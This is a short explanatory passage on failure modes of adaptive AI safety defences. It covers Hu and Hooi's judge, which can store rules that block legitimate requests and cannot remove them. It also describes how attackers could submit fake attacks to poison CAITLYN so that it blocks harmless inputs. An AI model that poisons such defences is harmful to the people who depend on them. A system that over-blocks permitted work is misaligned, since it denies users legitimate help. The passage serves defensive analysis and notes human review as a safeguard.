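If Hu and Hooi's judge misclassifies a harmless answer as harmful, the system may store a rule that blocks legitimate requests, and it has no procedure for removing bad rules. An attacker could also cause such errors on purpose. CAITLYN can share what it learns between installations, and its developers warn that someone posing as an ordinary user could submit fake attacks to make the defence block harmless inputs. Ming and colleagues have staff confirm each new threat partly for this reason.
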